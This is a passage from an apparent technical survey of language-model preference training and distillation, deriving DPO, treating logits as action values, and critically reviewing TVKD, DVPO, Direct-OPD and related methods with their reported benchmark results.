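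$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\Big],$$

where $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference. The solution multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

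The rescaling factor $Z(x)$ is impractical to compute, but it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we compare two of them. Putting the difference in reward into the Bradley-Terry model gives the DPO loss for a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\Big)\Big].$$

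With $\beta = 1$, a model that has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one assigns the label a probability of 0.8.

### Logits as action values

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* (2024) applies this reasoning to single tokens. A language model's probabilities have the same form as those of the optimal policy in contrastive preference learning, so we can interpret its logits, multiplied by $\beta$, as action values. The state value is then a log-sum-exp over the vocabulary:

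$$V(s) = \beta\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}.$$

*From $r$ to $Q^*$* also proves that each reward function for this process has exactly one optimal action-value function. The reward that corresponds to given action values is the implied reward from inverse preference learning.

The logits of any model are therefore the optimal action values for some reward, but preference training doesn't determine which one. In state 1 of the two-state task with $\beta = 1$, logits of 0.5 for left and 3 for right give a state value of 3.08. Logits of −2.5 and 0 give the same probabilities but a state value of 0.08. The DPO loss depends only on probabilities, so it is the same in both cases. If we used log-probabilities in place of the logits, the state value (their log-sum-exp) would be zero for every prefix.

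A state value computed this way therefore depends entirely on the part of the logits that the labels don't determine. It might still be informative, because a network may happen to produce larger logits for better prefixes, but only experiments can show whether this happens.

### Adding changes in the teacher's value

Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, use these state values to train small language models. They argue that small models find it especially hard to learn from labels that show only which response won. Their method, Teacher Value-based Knowledge Distillation (TVKD), starts with a large teacher trained with DPO. For each token, it adds to the learner's reward a multiple $\alpha$ of the change in the teacher's state value:

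$$\psi(s,a) = V^T(s') - V^T(s).$$

This is an example of potential-based reward shaping. Kwon and colleagues rely on a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell, according to which adding changes in a function of the state, called a potential, leaves the optimal policy the same. The changes cancel along a path, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. For example, give the two-state task a potential of 1 in state 0, 2 in state 1 and 0 at the end:

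| Path | Original return | Added by shaping | New return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| Detour, then left | 0.5 | (2 − 1) + (0 − 2) = −1 | −0.5 |
| Detour, then right | 3 | (2 − 1) + (0 − 2) = −1 | 2 |

Every path loses 1, so the order of the paths stays the same. But the detour now earns a reward of 1 immediately, which can help a learner discover that it leads somewhere good. If the teacher's log-probabilities or action values were added at each step instead, they would not cancel in this way and could change which policy is best.

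The theorem requires every ending to have the same potential, normally zero. In text generation, the final state is the complete response, so it depends on every token the learner chose. Suppose two responses have rewards of 1 and 0, and the teacher's state values at the end are 0 and 2. With $\alpha = 1$, the shaped returns are 1 and 2, apart from a shared constant, so the second response now has the higher return. Kwon and colleagues overlook this in their proof because they treat the final value as independent of the actions.

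The same problem appears in the loss. Both responses start from the same prompt, so the starting value cancels and the TVKD loss simplifies to

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\pi(y^+|x) - \beta\log\pi(y^-|x) - \alpha\big[V^T(\text{end}^+) - V^T(\text{end}^-)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

If both final values are zero, the teacher has no effect on training. If they differ, the guarantee doesn't apply. In the experiments, results changed with $\alpha$, so the final values evidently differed.

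TVKD uses the teacher's values to set how far apart the learner should push the scores of each pair of responses. Suppose the learner already scores the preferred response higher by 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.7. Without the teacher, the pair's weight in the next update is σ(−1) = 0.27. The weight rises to σ(−1 + 0.7 × 2) = 0.60 if the teacher's final value is higher by 2 for the preferred response, and falls to σ(−1 − 0.7 × 2) = 0.08 if it is higher by 2 for the rejected one. The learner therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the teacher's values agree most strongly with the label.

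### Results with small learners

The main measure was MT-Bench, on which another language model rates answers out of 10. The table compares plain DPO with TVKD on the same preference dataset.

| Teacher | Learner | Learner's parameters | DPO | TVKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Danube3-500M | 0.5 billion | 3.21 | 3.22 |
| Mistral-7B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 3.28 | 3.38 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 3.70 | 3.97 |
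| LLaMA-3.1-8B | LLaMA-3.2-3B | 3 billion | 5.08 | 5.19 |

TVKD came first in every row, including against other methods, but most of the gains are small. The same 1-billion-parameter learner, trained with DPO, which doesn't use a teacher, scored 3.28 in one experiment and 3.70 in the other. This difference is larger than any gain in the table, so details of the set-up or chance may affect the scores more than the teacher's values do.

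TVKD's strongest result was with the LLaMA teacher and the 1-billion-parameter learner. TVKD also beat 12 other methods on a second preference dataset, where it scored 3.98 and DPO scored 3.77. The teachers scored 5.74 and 5.63, so the learner remained far behind. Training took about three hours on four consumer graphics cards. It takes little compute because the program calculates the teacher's logits once for the existing responses and generates no new text.

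In one ablation, Kwon and colleagues replaced the state value with other quantities computed from the teacher's output. The last column shows how often a judge preferred the resulting model to the one trained with TVKD.

| Quantity added | MT-Bench | Wins against TVKD |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's log-probability of the token | 3.43 | 32.5% |
| Teacher's logit for the token | 3.61 | 37.2% |
| Change in average logit | 3.45 | 49.4% |
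| Change in highest probability | 3.79 | 36.1% |
| Change in gap between the two highest probabilities | 3.90 | 48.8% |
| Change in log-sum-exp (TVKD) | 3.97 | – |

Quantities that depend on the chosen token did badly, as the theory suggests. However, the gap between the teacher's two highest next-token probabilities did almost as well as the log-sum-exp, even though it measures the teacher's confidence and not a state value. The benefit may therefore come from that confidence rather than from an estimate of future reward.

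Another test casts more doubt on the values. It measured how often each score ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. The shaping term did so 26% of the time and the log-probability 20%, so the teacher's values, taken literally, usually favour the response that people rejected. Kwon and colleagues present this result as evidence for the shaping term, but guessing would be right half the time.

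The kind of teacher also mattered. On the second dataset, the learner scored 3.98 with a DPO-trained teacher and 3.96 with a publicly released instruction-tuned model. It scored 3.73 with a teacher trained only to imitate good answers, slightly less than DPO scored without a teacher. Kwon and colleagues did not test weak teachers, and they warn that inaccurate values could lead the learner to a worse policy.

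### Training a value model once

*Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains a separate model to predict values instead of interpreting logits as values. PPO training for language models usually keeps four models in memory: the policy, a fixed reference copy, a reward model, and a value model that learns alongside the policy. The reward model is already fixed when this training begins, so training adds no new information about people's preferences. Huang and colleagues conclude that it should be possible to learn the values in advance from the same data.

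Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), has two stages:

1. **Train the value model.** Each recorded response has one score. The program gives this score as the reward for the last token and zero for all the others, then fits $Q$ by temporal-difference learning. The value of a prefix becomes the expected score of the finished response.
2. **Train the policy.** The program freezes the value model. The policy writes responses, the value model scores every token, and PPO makes the high-scoring tokens more likely.

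The value model also receives a sample of question-and-answer pairs from a policy, intended to show which policy will continue the text.

The second stage uses no reward model, but the scores used in the first stage may have come from one. In some experiments, the scores came from a public dataset that rates responses from several models, and in others they came from an existing reward model. Huang and colleagues also trained a value model on preference labels alone, scoring the preferred response +1 and the other −1. It ranked held-out pairs correctly 68% of the time, compared with 65% for a value model trained on a reward model's scores. This is encouraging, but ranking finished responses is easier than guiding a policy token by token.

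Scores of +1 and −1 also differ in meaning from Bradley-Terry scores, which account for the quality of the opposing response. A model that minimises squared error predicts a response's average score, which is twice its win rate minus 1. A good response therefore gets a lower value than a mediocre one if the dataset compares the good one only with excellent responses and the mediocre one with poor ones.

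### Savings and scores

The next table compares DVPO with PPO on two base models first trained to imitate good answers. Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a fixed opponent's. The resource figures are for eight A100 processors.

| | 3 billion parameters: PPO | 3 billion: DVPO | 8 billion: PPO | 8 billion: DVPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 5.33 | 5.73 | 4.98 | 5.01 |
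| Arena-Hard | 13.5 | 15.1 | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| AlpacaEval | 11.5 | 12.3 | 11.1 | 11.3 |
| Memory per processor | 41 GB | 28 GB | 79 GB | 60 GB |
| Time per training step | 23 s | 13 s | 70 s | 48 s |

DVPO holds three models in memory instead of PPO's four and updates only one of them. With the larger model, it reached its best performance after about 800 steps, compared with 1,250 for PPO. These figures leave out the first stage, but training the value model takes about as much compute as training the reward model that PPO needs.

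The scores were almost the same for the larger base model. DVPO had a bigger lead when it started from instruction-tuned models. With Llama3-8B-Instruct, it scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard and 42.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 36.3 and 35.0 for PPO. These results are good evidence that a frozen value model can replace one that learns during training without lowering scores on these tests, but weaker evidence that it is better.

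Huang and colleagues illustrate the token values with the question "As an island, is Beijing located in Asia?" In a response beginning "Beijing is not an island", the word "not" gets a value of 0.21, the highest in the sequence. In one beginning "Beijing is an island", the words "is" and "an" get −0.62 and −0.48. Both responses start with "Beijing is", but these shared tokens get different values. For example, "is" gets −0.26 in the first response and −0.62 in the second. A function of only the prefix and the next token would give the same value in both. The model also receives samples of other answers, which might explain the difference, but then those samples affect the values more than most words in the response do.

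### When the policy moves and the values don't

The value of a prefix depends on which model will finish it. DVPO's value model learns from recorded responses, so its values reflect how the models that wrote those responses would continue. These values can become out of date as the policy improves. In the two-state task, values learned from the original teacher would still favour safe over the detour after the learner had started going right. For a language model, the detour might be an ambitious line of argument that the older models usually got wrong but the learner could now complete.

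Huang and colleagues argue that rewards in such tasks hardly depend on the policy, because a correct answer is correct whoever writes it. This holds for finished responses but not for prefixes. They also prove that training with frozen values gives nearly the same updates as training with values derived from the reward model. The proof assumes that both sets of values are close to the true values of the policy being trained. A frozen model can satisfy this assumption at the start of training, but the proof does not show that its values stay accurate later.

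They acknowledge that fixed guidance may fail when conditions change a lot, and suggest periodically refreshing the value model with new preference data. On prompts from another dataset, the value model's accuracy fell from 68% to 63% with the 8-billion-parameter model. PPO's own value model scored 58% there, although it was meant to predict the results of only one policy. However, accuracy on new prompts doesn't show how well the value model handles new behaviour. A better test would measure the frozen model's accuracy on prefixes that the policy writes late in training, using the policy's own continuations. The penalty for moving away from the reference model probably limits the problem, but it also limits how much the policy can improve.

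### Learning from a weaker model

In all these experiments, the teacher was larger than the learner or had learned from a range of other models. The performance difference lemma and AURORAE's guarantee both allow a learner to surpass a weak teacher, provided that the teacher's values are accurate. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) test whether a small language model can improve a stronger one.

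Their method, Direct-OPD, compares the small model after reinforcement learning, $T$, with the same model before it, $T_0$. For each token the learner might write, the reward is

$$\Delta(s,a) = \log\pi_T(a|s) - \log\pi_{T_0}(a|s).$$

The justification is the identity behind DPO, used in the opposite direction. DPO starts with preferences and finds a policy, while Direct-OPD starts with two policies and recovers the reward that would explain the change between them, up to a scale and a constant for each prompt. The learner maximises this reward with a penalty for moving away from its own starting policy, $L_0$. For complete responses, the solution is

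$$\pi(y|x) \propto \pi_{L_0}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi_T(y|x)}{\pi_{T_0}(y|x)}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

Suppose training raised the small teacher model's probability of checking its work from 10% to 30%, and the learner already checks half the time. Copying the teacher would lower the learner's rate to 30%. Direct-OPD with $\alpha = 1$ instead increases the learner's odds of checking by the same factor as the teacher's, which raises the learner's rate to 79%.

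A single token's log-ratio is better understood as the small model's advantage than as a reward, by the identity that contrastive preference learning uses. This fits how Feng and colleagues use it, since they credit each token only with its own log-ratio and ignore those that follow. This interpretation also means that the signal reflects how the small model would continue the text.

The teacher had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from mathematics problems whose answers a program could check. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, before and after training. The first row shows the effect of the teacher's own reinforcement learning, and the other rows show the effect of Direct-OPD.

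| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 1.5 billion parameters | 28.5 → 51.3 | 24.0 → 37.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 48.3 → 58.3 | 36.8 → 43.2 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 56.7 → 63.1 | 40.5 → 48.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.5 → 77.6 | 65.6 → 68.8 |

The last two learners improved even though they were already better than the trained teacher. When R1-Distill-7B copied the teacher's probabilities instead, its score on AIME 2024 fell from 56.7 to about 50. This is good evidence that a weak teacher's changes can be useful even when its behaviour isn't worth copying.

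The method also takes little compute if someone has already trained the small model. The transfer took about 4 hours on 8 processors. Running 1,500 steps of reinforcement learning took about 160 hours on 32 processors for the small model and 320 hours for the 7-billion-parameter one. For the same number of steps, training the small model and transferring the result gave better scores than training the large model directly.

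The teachers learned from checkable answers, so the experiment doesn't test the method on preference labels. The same log-ratio can be computed for a small model trained with DPO, but a reward inferred from people's choices may be less reliable than one based on correct answers. The theory also assumes that the teacher's training included a penalty for moving away from its starting point, but Feng and colleagues set that penalty to zero in their own reinforcement learning runs. Their log-ratio therefore measures what changed during training, but it can't be interpreted precisely as a reward.

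### When the transfer fails

Feng and colleagues found that the signal is reliable only for text on which the small model's changes are meaningful. If the penalty is too weak, the learner drifts into text to which both versions of the teacher assign low probability, where the log-ratio can be large but is mostly noise. A penalty that is too strong prevents the learner from using the signal at all. The best setting differed between pairs of models, and a higher average reward did not reliably mean better answers.

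Longer responses caused a similar problem. Training on the first 2,000 tokens of each response gave an average score of 48.8, while training on the first 6,000 gave 45.6, even though it moved the learner further in the teacher's direction. Feng and colleagues suggest that the small model's log-ratio becomes unreliable late in a response, where the text is less like what that model would generate.

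In theory, the log-ratio between two policies reveals a reward only if one policy came from improving the other on that reward. Wu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation*, trained one 8-billion-parameter learner with nine different pairs of models. When one model in the pair had trained on the task, the learner gained between 10 and 32 points. Pairs that differed only in size gave much smaller gains, even though the larger model was better at the task. The results fit the theory, because a larger model differs from a smaller one in many ways unrelated to the task.

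Comparing only the start and end of training can also miss changes in between. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) adds a version of the teacher from the middle of its training and reduces the signal wherever the early and late changes point in opposite directions. *Allspark* (2026) does not use log-ratios. A small trained model and a stronger untrained one take turns continuing the same chain of reasoning, and the stronger model gives the answer. This improved accuracy in various settings, so weak teachers can help without passing on values.

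### Does a likely step make success more likely?

Many methods that train a model to imitate a teacher assume that a token is good if the teacher assigns it high probability. *Expected Reasoning-Step Return Unifies On-Policy Learning from Rewards and Teachers* (He and Li, 2026) tested this assumption on mathematics problems, with Qwen3-1.7B as the learner and a stronger 4-billion-parameter model as the teacher.

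They sampled 30,000 reasoning steps from 6,000 of the learner's solutions. For each step, they had the learner finish the solution 128 times from just before the step and 128 times from just after it. The change in the share of correct answers estimates the step's advantage under the learner's policy. They then compared this estimate with the teacher's likelihood for the step, based on the average log-probability of its tokens.

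In solutions that ended with the right answer, the correlation was −0.10, so steps the teacher gave higher probability tended to help slightly less. In solutions that ended with a wrong answer, it was +0.09. The ratio of the teacher's probability to the learner's gave similar correlations, −0.09 and +0.11. Each of these explains only about 1% of the variation. Noise in the estimated advantages is part of the reason they are so weak, but the increase in the learner's own probability of the correct answer after each step had a correlation of 0.25 in the solutions that ended with the right answer.

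He and Li suggest that a teacher's likelihood mainly reflects its own habits, but the change of sign has another possible explanation. Routine steps, such as restating the problem, are easy to predict and have an advantage close to zero. In successful solutions, less predictable steps are more often helpful, so likelihood and advantage are negatively correlated. In failed solutions, they are more often mistakes, so the correlation is positive. A teacher's likelihood could then reflect how routine a step is without being biased against good steps. Under either explanation, it is a poor substitute for an action value.

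The finding doesn't contradict Direct-OPD, which uses the change in a teacher's likelihood during training instead of the likelihood itself. Scoring the same 30,000 steps with a small model's log-ratio would test whether that change tracks the learner's advantage.

He and Li also measured how much the teacher's suggestions helped by replacing one of the learner's steps with the teacher's and letting the learner finish. In failed solutions, the replacement raised the chance of a correct answer by 6.4 percentage points on average, compared with 2.2 points for a less capable teacher. In successful solutions, it raised the chance by only 0.7 points, while the learner's original steps had raised it by 3.2. Selection explains part of this second gap, because successful solutions tend to be those whose steps happened to help. He and Li used the pattern to design a training method that reinforces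 the learner's own successful solutions and follows the teacher only on failed ones. Across eight benchmarks, the learner averaged 59.4%, compared with 54.0% when it learned only from the teacher and 50.5% with a standard method that used only rewards.
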